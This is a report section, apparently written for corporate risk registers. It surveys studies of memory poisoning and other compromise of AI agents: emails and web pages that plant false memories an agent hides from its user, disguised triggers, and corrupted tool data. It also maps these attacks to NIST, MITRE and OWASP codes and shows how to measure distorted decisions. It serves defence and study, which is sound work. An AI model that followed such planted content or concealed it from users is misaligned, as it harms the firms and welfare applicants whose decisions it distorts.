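An agent that reads its user's inbox takes in material from anyone who knows the address. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested this with an attack they call GhostWriter. They gave five memory agents a simulated working week of emails, meetings and calendar events, then sent malicious content by email or calendar invitation in 16 scenarios. They ran each agent on four models and repeated each scenario five times.

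The agents stored the malicious content in about 98% of cases, and it changed their behaviour in about 60%. Torres and colleagues describe the 60% as activation after retrieval, so the share of all attempts that succeeded may be lower. The storage rate is high mostly because these agents save almost everything they process. ExpeL, the agent least likely to follow the planted content, treats memories as examples of past work, which makes it less inclined to accept them as facts.

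The filter PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, caught 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. Another filter, DataFilter, caught none of either kind.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with a harder task, who can send only one email, never sees how the agent responds, and has to keep the user from noticing. The attack, MemGhost, uses a language model trained on a local imitation of a personal agent. After training, the model can write an email to plant a new false memory in a single attempt.

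An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, its reply to the user didn't reveal this, and the memory affected a later session. Zhang and colleagues tested 56 cases that they had kept out of the training:

| Agent and model | Agent runs unprompted in the background | User asks the agent to check email |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

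These rates mainly show how often an email can deliver a false memory that is already known to work. Zhang and colleagues put the false memory from each of 200 candidate cases directly into OpenClaw, kept the 108 cases that produced the intended behaviour, and drew the 56 test cases from those, so the rates don't apply to every false memory an attacker might try. Five simpler handwritten attacks never succeeded against the same two models, which suggests that a casual attacker would have had much more trouble.

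The researchers also tried having the user ask what the agent had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the attack's success rate fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, because the agent usually disclosed what had happened. But the agent still stored the false memory in 68% of cases, so the user would have to read the reply and delete the entry. Asking also doesn't help when the agent checks email in the background, because no user is there to ask.

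### Memory that stores selectively

Selective memory systems extract a few facts from a conversation and rewrite them before saving. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, found that this stops most older attacks. Those attacks often pair a trigger, a phrase that later activates the attack, with the content the attacker wants the agent to follow. A selective memory system may discard the trigger, reword it, or save it separately from the content. One older attack, AgentPoison, succeeded in 43% to 72% of tests on a plain document store, but in at most 2% on Mem0, a selective memory system.

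Wang and colleagues then designed an attack for selective memory. It disguises the trigger as a name, which the system is less likely to reword, and joins it to the malicious content in one coherent statement. They tested the attack on personal, medical and financial agents with three memory systems, with 2,000 harmless entries already in each memory. One poisoned entry produced the attacker's answer for 77% to 95% of questions containing the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed within about four percentage points of the unpoisoned agents', so a routine accuracy test probably wouldn't reveal the attack.

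The purchasing firm's supplier doesn't need this kind of trigger, because a buyer's request for a supplier is already likely to retrieve a note about a supplier. A hidden trigger is more useful to an attacker who wants the agent to behave normally until a particular moment.

### Attempts in real email

The studies above took place in test environments, but the promotional memory prompts described earlier came from ordinary use. Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. Free tools make such links easy to create, and the toolmakers advertise them as a way to get AI assistants to cite a website.

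Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. It says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people reported earlier. The count therefore supports treating the attack as real and current in a register, but it can't be used to estimate how many decisions the attack has distorted. The count may also miss many attempts, because the link behind a web page button appears in email traffic only if somebody emails it.

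These attacks can leave unusually good evidence because the link contains the whole prompt. A firm that keeps its email and click records can read exactly what the company behind the link asked the assistant to remember. Microsoft's security software lets investigators search up to 30 days of raw records. If a buyer clicks a link in March and signs a contract in May, an investigation that starts with the contract may be too late to find the click in those records.

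### Compromise that bypasses memory

Agent compromise means unauthorised influence over an agent's goal, instructions, tools, configuration or memory, so an agent with a clean memory can still be compromised. The other routes have less experimental evidence behind them than memory poisoning does, especially where several agents are involved.

**Goals.** Planted text can replace the task that the user set, as when the CV told a recruiter's system to approve it. An attacker can also change the goal through conversation alone. Torres and colleagues cite a June 2026 press report that hackers took over Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support chatbot into granting access. If the agent saves nothing, the changed goal disappears when the session ends, but its consequences remain. The source also remains, and can change the goal again the next time the agent reads it.

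**Tools.** An attacker who controls a tool can change its results or the description the model uses to decide when to call it. A price-comparison tool could consistently understate one supplier's prices, and the purchasing assistant would then reason correctly from false figures. The problem affects every agent connected to the tool and lasts as long as the firm uses it. Deleting the assistant's memories would not stop the false results. The firm would need to replace the tool and then check whether the assistant had saved any false prices.

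**Configuration.** OpenClaw keeps its instructions, identity and some of its memory in text files that the agent can edit. Zhang and colleagues' training method gave full weight to a false memory in a file that the agent loads every session, but only a fifth of that weight to one that the agent has to search for, because a loaded file affects the agent much more reliably. To repair an altered file, the firm would have to restore an earlier version, review the decisions made since the change, and check other files that the agent could have edited in the meantime.

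**Messages between agents.** *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the example of a customer support agent that can pass difficult cases to other agents. If an attacker compromises the support agent, the next agent may receive false information from a source it normally trusts. The effect can end with that case, or persist if the next agent saves the message.

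Shared memory spreads the distortion without any message. Wang and colleagues describe workplace assistants that serve everyone in a Slack channel from one memory, so something one member says can change the answers others receive.

| Route | How long it lasts | What to clean up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent memory | Until someone removes the entry and its copies | The entry, its copies, and decisions that used them |
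| Goal for one task | Usually one session | The source and the results of that task |
| Tool | As long as the agent uses it | The tool, and any of its results that agents have saved |
| Configuration | Every session until someone restores the file | The file, and decisions made since the change |
| Message from another agent | One task, or longer if the receiver saves it | The sender, and the memory of every receiver |

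### Why deleting the first entry may not be enough

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) separates two ways poisoned memory can last. The original entry may persist, or its content may propagate into new entries. For example, an agent might retrieve a false preference, follow it, and then save a record of the completed task. The new record may also contain the false preference, in which case deleting the original entry would leave a copy that can still influence the agent.

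Yang and colleagues built 155 task sequences to follow a single piece of planted text through later sessions, and tested them on five memory systems. All five were vulnerable, but the effects varied considerably.

Poisoned memories are difficult to repair without losing legitimate ones. Chen and colleagues ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of all cases and led to the intended harm in 50.3%. When asked to repair the poisoned memories, the agents removed or neutralised the malicious content while keeping all the legitimate memories the test required in only 56.1% of attempts.

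The choice of memory system affected repair more than it affected the attack's success. Replacing an agent's built-in memory with another system changed the repair rate by up to 41.3 percentage points and the attack's success rate by up to 16.1. A firm choosing a memory system should therefore test how well it recovers from an attack as well as how well it resists one.

Some distortions can't be fixed by deleting a single memory entry. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes a gradual drift in which an agent keeps reading biased sources until they dominate its memory. Each entry may look reasonable on its own, so the analyst has to examine the mix of sources.

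### The purchasing assistant's path

In the invented purchasing case, the false note takes the following path:

```text
Supplier's web page with a hidden instruction
        |
        v
Assistant reads the page
        |
        v
Assistant's save tool writes the note   <-- NOTE ENTERS MEMORY
        |
        v
Note stays in agent memory for some weeks
        |
        v
Buyer asks for a supplier; a search retrieves the note
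        |
        v
Assistant ranks the supplier first
        |
        v
Buyer signs the contract
```

In Dash and colleagues' terms, the note entered through an explicit instruction. The page contained a command to remember something, and nothing checked the entry before the assistant saved it. If the page had contained only a false claim about the supplier's reliability, and the assistant had judged the claim worth keeping, the channel would have been the standing policy. A filter for commands would have been less likely to catch that claim.

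To confirm this path, the firm would need a copy of the page as the assistant read it, since the supplier could have changed it afterwards. It would also need a log linking the note to that reading session and a record showing that the later search returned the note. Without the log, the note and the contract wouldn't rule out that a buyer had asked the assistant to prefer that supplier.

The clean-up should include the assistant's records of its own recommendations. If the assistant saved "chose this supplier for the last order" after the buyer signed, that record is accurate but could still raise the supplier's place in the next ranking, even after the firm deletes the original note.

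## Choosing labels from published threat taxonomies

Published threat taxonomies, which are coded lists of attack techniques or risk types, have names for most steps on the planted note's path. A firm that records these codes in its register can compare its entries with other firms' entries and look up the usual defences. The main taxonomies classify different things. NIST groups attacks by the attacker's goal, MITRE groups them by the steps the attacker takes, and OWASP lists the risks that people who build or run AI systems should manage. The same case can therefore have a correct label in all three, and each label gives a manager different information.

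### What the attacker wanted

Vassilev and colleagues give attacks codes that begin with "NISTAML". Most of their top-level groups for generative AI are attacker objectives, such as violating availability, integrity or privacy. Indirect prompt injection as a whole has the code NISTAML.015.

A more specific code, NISTAML.027, suits decision-integrity harm better. Vassilev and colleagues apply it to integrity attacks through indirect prompt injection. Their examples include false summaries, hidden sources, recommendations for fraudulent products, and hijacking an agent to perform the attacker's task instead of, or alongside, the user's. The hypothetical purchasing assistant resembles the product example, even if the supplier's goods are genuine.

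NISTAML.027 has two names. It is "Integrity Attacks" in the section on indirect prompt injection and "Misaligned Outputs" in the index. Someone who checks only the index might think the code refers to a badly trained model, so the register should include a short description with it, such as "NISTAML.027, integrity attack through indirect prompt injection".

Knowledge-base poisoning has no code of its own and comes under the same one. The attacker plants a document in the store that a RAG system searches, so that certain questions produce the attacker's answer. Vassilev and colleagues cite Phantom, a method that can achieve several different objectives with a single crafted document. "Data Poisoning" (NISTAML.013) doesn't fit a false memory because that code concerns the data used to train a model, and the planted note changes what the assistant reads without changing the model.

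The taxonomy's short section on agents mentions memory once, as a feature that some agents have. The section warns that attackers can hijack agents to run code or steal data, and describes security research on agents as being at an early stage. The taxonomy came out in March 2025, before the memory studies described earlier. It has no code for poisoned memory, so the planted note and the CV with hidden text both fall under NISTAML.027, although only the note persists.

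### What the attacker did

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In *ATLAS*, a tactic is what the attacker is trying to do at one stage of an attack, such as gaining access, and a technique is a way of doing it. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, starting with Reconnaissance and ending with Impact.

The closest technique to memory poisoning is AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), which means manipulating the context that an agent's model works from. It has two sub-techniques:

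- **Memory (AML.T0080.000)** changes what the system remembers across future chat sessions. The planted entry may contain harmful instructions or simply promote the attacker's interests, so a note that favours a supplier fits.
- **Thread (AML.T0080.001)** plants instructions in one conversation, where they affect the rest of that conversation. This can still last a long time and involve several people, as in a shared Slack channel.

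An analyst can often tell them apart by asking the same question in a new conversation. If the effect carries over, the content is probably in memory. If it disappears, that is weaker evidence that the content is not in memory, because the memory search may have missed a stored note.

MITRE lists AML.T0080 and both its sub-techniques under a single tactic, Persistence, which means keeping a foothold in the system. An attacker can achieve persistence without harming the firm, for example by planting a note that no search ever retrieves. If an entry's only label is AML.T0080.000, a manager can see that the attacker's influence may last but not what it could do to the business.

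The loss belongs under Impact. MITRE's description of that tactic includes business processes that look fine although an attacker has altered them, which is very close to the purchasing case. The individual techniques fit less well:

| Impact technique | What it covers | Fit with the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| External Harms (AML.T0048) | Harm outside the AI system, to the organisation, its users or the public | Good, but broad |
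| Financial Harm (AML.T0048.000) | Loss of money or property through theft, fraud, forgery or pressure to pay | Good if the hidden instruction amounts to fraud |
| User Harm (AML.T0048.003) | Harm to individual victims, as opposed to the organisation | Poor; the firm bears the loss |
| Reputational Harm (AML.T0048.001) | Damage to public trust in an organisation | Only if the case becomes public and damages trust |
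| Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Degrading a model's performance so that people lose confidence in it | Poor; the supplier wants the firm to keep trusting the assistant |
| Erode Dataset Integrity (AML.T0059) | Making a dataset less useful or trusted, so that people waste effort correcting it | Poor, for much the same reason |

None of these codes describes a wrong decision that somebody relied on, so the register still needs a plain sentence about the consequence.

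Other techniques cover the steps before the note enters memory. Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) includes an agent retrieving harmful content from a website, and Indirect Prompt Injection (AML.T0051.001) covers the planted instruction itself. At the end of July, MITRE also revised how it distinguishes three similar cases. If an attacker plants false data in a source that the victim controls or trusts, and a working tool retrieves it, the technique is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099). If the tool itself is malicious, the technique is AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110). If the content comes directly from the attacker's website, the technique may be Drive-by Compromise. The supplier controls its own page, so Drive-by Compromise fits best, although the name may make readers think of malware.

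MITRE also grades each technique's maturity as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Memory poisoning is Demonstrated and Financial Harm is Realized. An analyst shouldn't copy these grades into the likelihood column, because they describe a technique in general, not the chance of an attack on one firm's system.

### Which risk the organisation has to manage

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications. It now has separate top ten lists for agents and for applications built on language models.

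Memory and Context Poisoning is ASI06 on the agentic list. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry asks what happens when an agent "does not just process untrusted input, but carries it forward". The planted note is a clear example of untrusted input carried forward in this way.

ASI06 overlaps with other entries because poisoned memory can cause several of the problems on the list. It is hardest to distinguish from Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01). An unsigned summary of the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (ASI Top 10)*, describes ASI01 as redirecting an agent's objectives through prompt injection or manipulated context, and a false memory can also redirect them. A practical test is to delete the stored item and its copies. If the agent then returns to its proper goal, memory was sustaining the distortion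 and ASI06 is the better label. The CV case has nothing to delete from memory, so ASI01 fits it better.

Cascading Failures (ASI08) concerns a fault that spreads from one agent or system to others, so it does not cover a single assistant that repeatedly gives bad advice. Suppose a second agent reads the recommendation and adds the supplier to an approved list, which a third agent uses to renew contracts. ASI08 would then be a useful secondary label, because cleaning the first assistant's memory would not correct the approved list.

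*OWASP Top 10 Agentic*, a summary on a personal website, describes Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) as deceiving human operators into trusting an agent's output, so that they approve risky actions or disclose data. The label is more informative when the attack manipulates the person, for example if the planted text tells the assistant to invent a persuasive reason for its ranking. Almost every decision-integrity harm involving a human includes some trust, as when the buyer trusted a bad recommendation, so applying ASI09 on that basis alone would do little to distinguish one entry from another.

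Firms may encounter this list second-hand and incomplete. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, includes a version titled *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in its AI governance framework. That version lists ASI01, ASI06 and ASI09 but leaves out ASI08.

The list for language model applications has no separate entry for agent memory. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the 2026 entries, and several are relevant:

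- Prompt Injection, still in first place, covers the supplier's hidden instruction.
- Excessive Agency applies when an agent has more power to act than its task requires. It would be a reasonable secondary label if the purchasing assistant could sign contracts itself, but in this case the buyer signs.
- Data and Model Poisoning is mainly a label for corrupted training data, like NIST's similar code.
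- Vector and Embedding Weaknesses suits attacks on the search systems behind RAG, including false documents in a library.
- Misinformation is a better fit for false output that the model produces without an attacker.

Excessive Agency rose to third place in the 2026 OWASP ranking. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says this edition is the first to compare the community's ranking with a large body of incident data. He concludes that firms should limit what a fooled agent can reach. Zenity backs the project, but his advice is also sensible for a poisoned assistant. The ranking doesn't give any one firm's probability of an attack.

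The reordering can also make labels in a risk register ambiguous. In the 2025 list, LLM03 was Supply Chain and LLM06 was Excessive Agency, according to slides from the OWASP GenAI Security Project. Excessive Agency is now third, so an old "LLM03" label and a new one could refer to different risks. Analysts should write the year and the name as well as the number.

Microsoft's AI Red Team published a taxonomy of agent failure modes in April 2025. It separates security failures from safety failures, and failures new to agents from older ones that also affect them. Memory poisoning and agent compromise are separate entries, so the planted note would be labeled memory poisoning. The taxonomy also covers failures without an attacker, such as a model making something up, so it can help with cases that NIST leaves out. If the purchasing assistant misread a delivery record and saved the mistake,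 an analyst could label the failure without claiming that anyone attacked the firm.

### How much the frameworks cover

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, March 2026) compares how well 16 existing frameworks deal with systems of several agents. The researchers started from an 86-chapter technical description of such systems and used generative AI to look for threats in each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed these for accuracy and relevance. The researchers then organised the threats into 193 main items in nine categories, including memory poisoning, and scored each framework against every item on a three-point scale.

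The items are much more specific than OWASP's entries. One describes an approval screen that shows "Update customer record" while hiding direct changes to a live database. Another describes reviewers who get so many requests that they click "Approve All".

OWASP's work on agents had the best overall coverage, at 65.3%, and the best coverage of the design phase. A US defence toolkit for responsible generative AI had the best coverage of development and operation. The weakest category across all the frameworks was non-determinism, meaning that an agent may behave differently when given the same task twice. It averaged 1.231, followed by data leakage at 1.340. The researchers expected at least 2. Five of the 193 items had no coverage in any framework.

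The percentages are hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework reaches majority coverage of any single category, which seems to conflict with an overall score of 65.3%. Both results could be correct if the percentage is an average score divided by a maximum of 3. OWASP's average would then be about 1.96 (0.653 × 3), just below the expected minimum. But a framework that got the lowest score of 1 on every item would still have 33% coverage.

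The method also makes low scores more likely, because the researchers told the AI to explain how each threat differed from risks that NIST had already documented. The study therefore partly measures NIST's taxonomy against threats chosen because NIST had not covered them. The researchers name one type of expert review, which is a limited check on 1,700 machine-generated candidates, and their detailed literature survey was still under way when they published. The study gives some support for starting with OWASP's agentic list when an organisation runs several agents together. It can't show whether two analysts would choose the same label for a case, which matters just as much in a register.

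### A crosswalk and a rule for choosing

A crosswalk matches the entries in one taxonomy with the nearest entries in another. The matches below are working judgements, not official equivalents.

| What the attacker changed | NIST | MITRE | OWASP agentic list | OWASP language model list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt for one decision, with nothing stored | NISTAML.027 | AML.T0051.001, Indirect Prompt Injection | ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack | Prompt Injection |
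| Agent memory | NISTAML.027 if an indirect injection wrote the entry | AML.T0080.000, Memory | ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning | Prompt Injection |
| A document in a library the agent searches | Knowledge-base poisoning, under NISTAML.027 | AML.T0070, RAG Poisoning, or AML.T0099, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | ASI06 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| The results from a malicious tool | No specific code | AML.T0110.002, Runtime Response | ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Supply Chain |
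| The agent's configuration | No specific code | AML.T0081, Modify AI Agent Configuration | ASI01 if the change redirects the agent's goal | No close match |
| A message from another agent | NISTAML.027 if the message contains an injection | AML.T0051.001 | ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Prompt Injection |

Many cases match more than one row. If an analyst gives every matching code equal weight, a single incident can appear several times in the register's totals. One primary label prevents this, and secondary labels keep the remaining detail. The following rule is one way to choose them:

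1. Pick one taxonomy for all primary labels in the register. OWASP's agentic list is a reasonable choice for agents, because it has an entry for memory.
2. For the primary label, use the entry that best describes the altered asset. If the attacker altered nothing beyond the prompt for one decision, use the route instead.
3. Add up to one secondary label each for the route, the security property and the consequence, from any taxonomy. Leave a field without a code if nothing fits.
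4. If the evidence can't support a specific code, use the broader one above it. An analyst who can't tell memory from thread poisoning should use AML.T0080.
5. Record the taxonomy's edition and a sentence explaining the choice. Count each case only under its primary label.

The rule puts the altered asset first because it determines the clean-up. An objective label such as NISTAML.027 covers too many different cases for technical staff to know where to start. A good argument for putting the attacker's objective first is that senior managers can compare an integrity attack with a data theft more easily than a poisoned memory with a poisoned tool, but the secondary label for the property still gives them that comparison.

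### Labelling the planted note

Under this rule, the invented purchasing case has the following labels:

| Field | Label |
|---|---|
| Primary: altered asset | ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning |
| Secondary: route | AML.T0051.001, Indirect Prompt Injection |
| Secondary: property | NISTAML.027, integrity attack through indirect prompt injection |
| Secondary: consequence | AML.T0048, External Harms: the firm signs with the wrong supplier |

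Microsoft's invented shared-document case would have the same primary label but a different property label. NISTAML.039, which covers leaking private information from resources a system can access, describes the stolen schedule better than NISTAML.027 does.

The rule makes ASI06 the primary label for the purchasing case, because the assistant's stated goal never changed and the firm has to remove the false note. Another competent analyst might choose ASI01, because the firm told the assistant to find the best offer and the note made it favour one supplier, which can fairly be described as a hijacked goal. But an ASI01 label might lead the firm to buy a better filter for web pages and leave the note in memory. ASI01 could still go in the explanation.

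The two analysts might also disagree about the consequence. One might choose Financial Harm because the supplier used a hidden instruction to win money it would not have earned. The other might object that MITRE's definition requires theft, fraud, forgery or pressure, which a marketing trick may not involve. The firm's lawyers may take months to decide whether it was fraud. Until then, External Harms is the safer code, and the plain description beside it records the loss either way.

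If the firm has no log of how the assistant came to save the note, the analysts should leave the route blank and mark ASI06 as provisional, because they can't yet say that anyone poisoned the memory.

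## Measuring how far decisions were distorted

Two poisoned notes can have the same labels in a register even if one changes a fifth of the assistant's recommendations and the other changes none. To tell them apart, the firm has to compare the assistant's decisions with and without each note. Each of the main measures captures part of a note's effect. "Excess flip rate" is a working term in this report.

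| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Injection success rate | Attempts that get the attacker's content into memory | Whether the content ever affects a decision |
| Attack success rate | Test cases in which the system does what the attacker wanted | Whether it would have done the same anyway |
| Flip rate | Decisions that differ between a clean and a poisoned run of the same case | How many would have differed by chance |
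| Excess flip rate | The flip rate under poisoning, minus the flip rate between two clean runs | Whether the new decisions are worse |
| Severity-weighted error | Wrong decisions, with serious ones counting for more | Who bears the harm |
| Subgroup harm | Wrong decisions among the people or cases the attacker targeted | Harm to groups nobody thought to check |
| Persistence | Later sessions in which the effect still appears | How much each affected decision matters |
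| Dwell time | Time between the poisoning and its discovery | How many decisions the agent made in that time |

### From stored content to changed decisions

Injection success is easy to measure because the tester only has to look in the memory, but it can greatly overstate the damage. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the attacker's content passed the first check, when it was written to memory, in 91.1% of cases on average. The agent later recalled it in 76.1%, but it shaped the agent's decision in only 53.7%. The largest drop came after recall, when the agent had retrieved the false content but didn't act on it.

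Rates with the same name can also measure different things. For "attack success rate", Dash and colleagues count stored content, while Yang and colleagues count attacks that work in the same session in which the agent reads the planted text. An analyst who copies a rate into a register should therefore include its definition.

The attack success rate is a good measure for actions an agent would rarely take on its own, such as forwarding invoices to a stranger. It works less well for recommendations, because a supplier with good prices will sometimes rank first on merit, and the rate counts those cases as successful attacks. To separate them from real successes, the firm needs to run each case with and without the note.

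### A worked test of the purchasing assistant

Suppose the firm tests its assistant on 200 purchasing cases (all figures in this test are invented). The assistant handles each case three times, twice with clean memory and then once with the planted note added. Every run starts from the same saved copy of the memory, so the assistant can't read what it saved in an earlier run. A case "flips" in a later run if the assistant ranks a different supplier first than it did in the first clean run.

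| | Flips in the clean repeat | Same in the clean repeat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips in the poisoned run | 4 | 42 | 46 |
| Same in the poisoned run | 4 | 150 | 154 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

The flip rate under poisoning is 46/200, or 23%. The assistant's decision also changes in 8 of 200 cases, or 4%, without poisoning. The excess flip rate is therefore 23 − 4 = 19 percentage points.

A different set of 200 cases would give a somewhat different result, so the firm should also calculate a confidence interval. The usual formula for paired results depends on the cases that flip in one run only. Here *b* is the 42 cases that flip only under poisoning, *c* is the 4 that flip only in the clean repeat, and *n* is 200:

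$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{42-4}{200} = 0.19$$

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{46-7.22}}{200} \approx 0.0311$$

$$0.19 \pm 1.96 \times 0.0311 \approx 0.129 \text{ to } 0.251$$

The 95% interval runs from about 12.9 to 25.1 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference. McNemar's test, which *Utility Under Attack* (2026) uses in its study of poisoned agent memory, supports the same conclusion. If the note had no effect, the 46 cases that flipped in only one of the two runs should split about 23 to 23. A split as uneven as 42 to 4 would then occur less than once in a million tests.

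The result doesn't show which of the 42 flips the note caused, since a few would probably have happened anyway. Investigating a single contract would still require its own series of paired runs. The 19-point figure applies only to the mix of cases in the test. If the firm mostly chose categories in which the supplier competes, the figure will be too high for its purchasing as a whole.

The interval also assumes that the cases are independent. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), 36 test scenarios produced only six distinct retrieved texts. The interval for one of the paper's rates was 93.6% to 96.9% when every trial was counted separately, but 55.1% to 99.7% when it was based on the six distinct texts. If the 200 purchasing cases are minor variations on a handful of real requests, the firm's interval is much too narrow.

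### Financial advice based on corrupted data

Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) applied paired runs to financial advice in *AgentDrift*. They replayed dialogues from a public dataset for 10 users, with 23 steps per user, and ran them on seven models, which gave 1,610 pairs of decisions. At each step, the agent looked up market data and news, recommended three to five of ten stocks, and updated a short memory of the user's risk tolerance, goals, constraints and recent choices. Every stock had a risk score from 1 (defensive) to 5 (speculative).

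In the contaminated runs, the researchers corrupted what the tools returned in four ways at once:

- They reversed the risk scores, so that Tesla's 5 became a 1.
- They altered the volatility, loss and return figures to match the false scores.
- They put three false headlines ahead of the real news.
- They added a very risky leveraged fund and displayed its risk as 1.

The study more closely resembles a case of a compromised tool than the purchasing assistant's poisoned memory, because nobody planted a note in the agent's memory. The agent could, however, save conclusions it had drawn from the false data.

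The effect was often immediate. When one cautious investor asked for suitable stocks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended Verizon, Procter & Gamble, Linde and ExxonMobil in the clean run, but Simon Property, 3M and Amazon in the contaminated run. The average true risk score rose from 1.5 to 4, although the agent's memory was identical in both runs.

Wu and colleagues compared two lists of stocks using a "drift" score, which is 0 for identical lists and rises as the order and the choice of stocks diverge. They also compared each list with experts' rankings, using a standard quality score. In the table below, "quality kept" is the contaminated run's quality score relative to the clean run's, averaged over the steps. A step counts as unsuitable if at least one recommended stock exceeds the user's risk limit.

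| Model | Quality kept | Drift, clean to contaminated | Drift between two clean runs | Unsuitable steps when contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.115 | 0.301 | 0 | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.029 | 0.267 | 0 | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.249 | 0.399 | 0 | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.046 | 0.402 | 0.230 | 88.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.384 | 0.174 | 92.6% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.988 | 0.670 | Not measured | 67.8% |
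| Mistral Large 3 | 1.095 | 0.404 | Not measured | 90.0% |

A manager who watched only the quality score would have seen nothing wrong. The expert rankings were the same for every user, so replacing a safe stock with a risky one lowered the agent's score only slightly, even for a cautious user. When the researchers gave no credit for unsuitable stocks, the contaminated runs scored only 51% to 74% as high as the clean runs.

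The percentages in the last column overstate the effect of the attack. With only ten stocks to choose from, the agents often recommended something unsuitable in the clean runs too, at rates between 46% and 78%. The corruption raised Claude's rate by about 14 percentage points, from 78.3% to 92.6%.

Counting unsuitable steps also gives a strange result when the researchers weaken the attack. If they moved each risk score by no more than one point and left out the headlines and the fund, Claude's rate was 93.9%, slightly higher than under the full attack. The measure treats one slightly risky stock the same as a wildly speculative one, and it was already near its ceiling. A severity-weighted version avoids this:

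$$\text{severity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\; r_t - b)$$

Here *T* is the number of steps, *r* is the true risk of the riskiest stock recommended at step *t*, and *b* is the user's limit. As one would expect, the score rose with the strength of the attack, from 1.383 for the clean runs to 1.548 for the weaker attack and 1.652 for the full one.

### Separating the memory path from chance

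False data can distort a recommendation directly, or it can change the agent's memory and distort later recommendations. Wu and colleagues separated these paths with two further experiments on Claude. In one, the agent saw corrupted tool results, but the researchers reset its memory to the clean version at every step. In the other, the agent saw clean tool results but used the memory from the contaminated run.

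| Condition | Drift | Drift minus 0.174 | Unsuitable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted tools and memory | 0.384 | 0.210 | 92.6% |
| Corrupted tools only | 0.314 | 0.140 | 94.8% |
| Contaminated memory only | 0.186 | 0.012 | 83.0% |

The researchers conclude that unsuitable recommendations came mainly from the immediate data, while drift came from both that data and memory, with memory alone producing 49% of the full drift. The evidence about unsuitable recommendations is fairly strong. The 49% is doubtful because two clean runs of Claude differed by 0.174. Subtracting that difference from the drift attributed to memory is a rough correction, but it leaves almost nothing. Unsuitable steps did rise from 78.3% to 83.0%, which suggests that memory had some effect, but ten users are too few to be confident about such a small difference.

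The same problem affects the study's result for false headlines. Headlines alone produced a drift of 0.176, which the researchers report as statistically significant. But they compared that drift with zero, when the relevant comparison was the drift of 0.174 between clean runs.

These results don't show that poisoned memory is harmless, because the agent in this study could save its conclusions about the user only by choosing from fixed lists. It had nowhere to store a sentence like "this supplier is the trusted choice".

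Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and testers sometimes set it to zero to try to remove chance variation. For Claude, this only reduced the drift between clean runs from 0.174 to 0.155. Three models that the researchers ran on their own computers without random sampling gave identical results each time. A firm that uses a model through a supplier's service should expect some variation at any setting. It should repeat the clean run at the setting its staff use, since the assistant behaves slightly differently at temperature zero.

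### How an average hides a targeted attack

An attacker who wants to harm one group can leave most decisions alone. Overall accuracy then falls by the group's share of all cases multiplied by the rise in its error rate. If a group makes up 1% of cases and its error rate rises by 75 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only 0.75 percentage points.

In *The Containment Gap*, Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested memory poisoning on a simulated agent that approves or denies welfare claims. In their first experiment, the rule was to approve any household with more than two people and an income below $40,000. At claim 11 of 40, the researchers wrote a false policy note into the agent's memory, telling it to deny applicants from Region B with incomes below $30,000. Because they planted the note themselves, the experiment measures only the effect of a stored note, not how easily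 an outsider could plant one.

In three runs on a small model, Qwen-2.5 3B, the agent denied every eligible applicant the note targeted after the note appeared, and its wrongful denial rate for Region B reached 88.9%. This attack was easy to see because overall accuracy fell from 90.8% to 55.8%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o also followed the note every time but made fewer mistakes on other claims. Their accuracy fell from 100% to 87.5%, or 5 wrong decisions out of 40.

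A harder version used five eligibility conditions and 80 claims for each test:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, clean | Claude Sonnet 4.6, poisoned | GPT-4o-mini, clean | GPT-4o-mini, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 90% |
| Wrongful denials in Region B | 0% | 75% | 25% | 87.5% |

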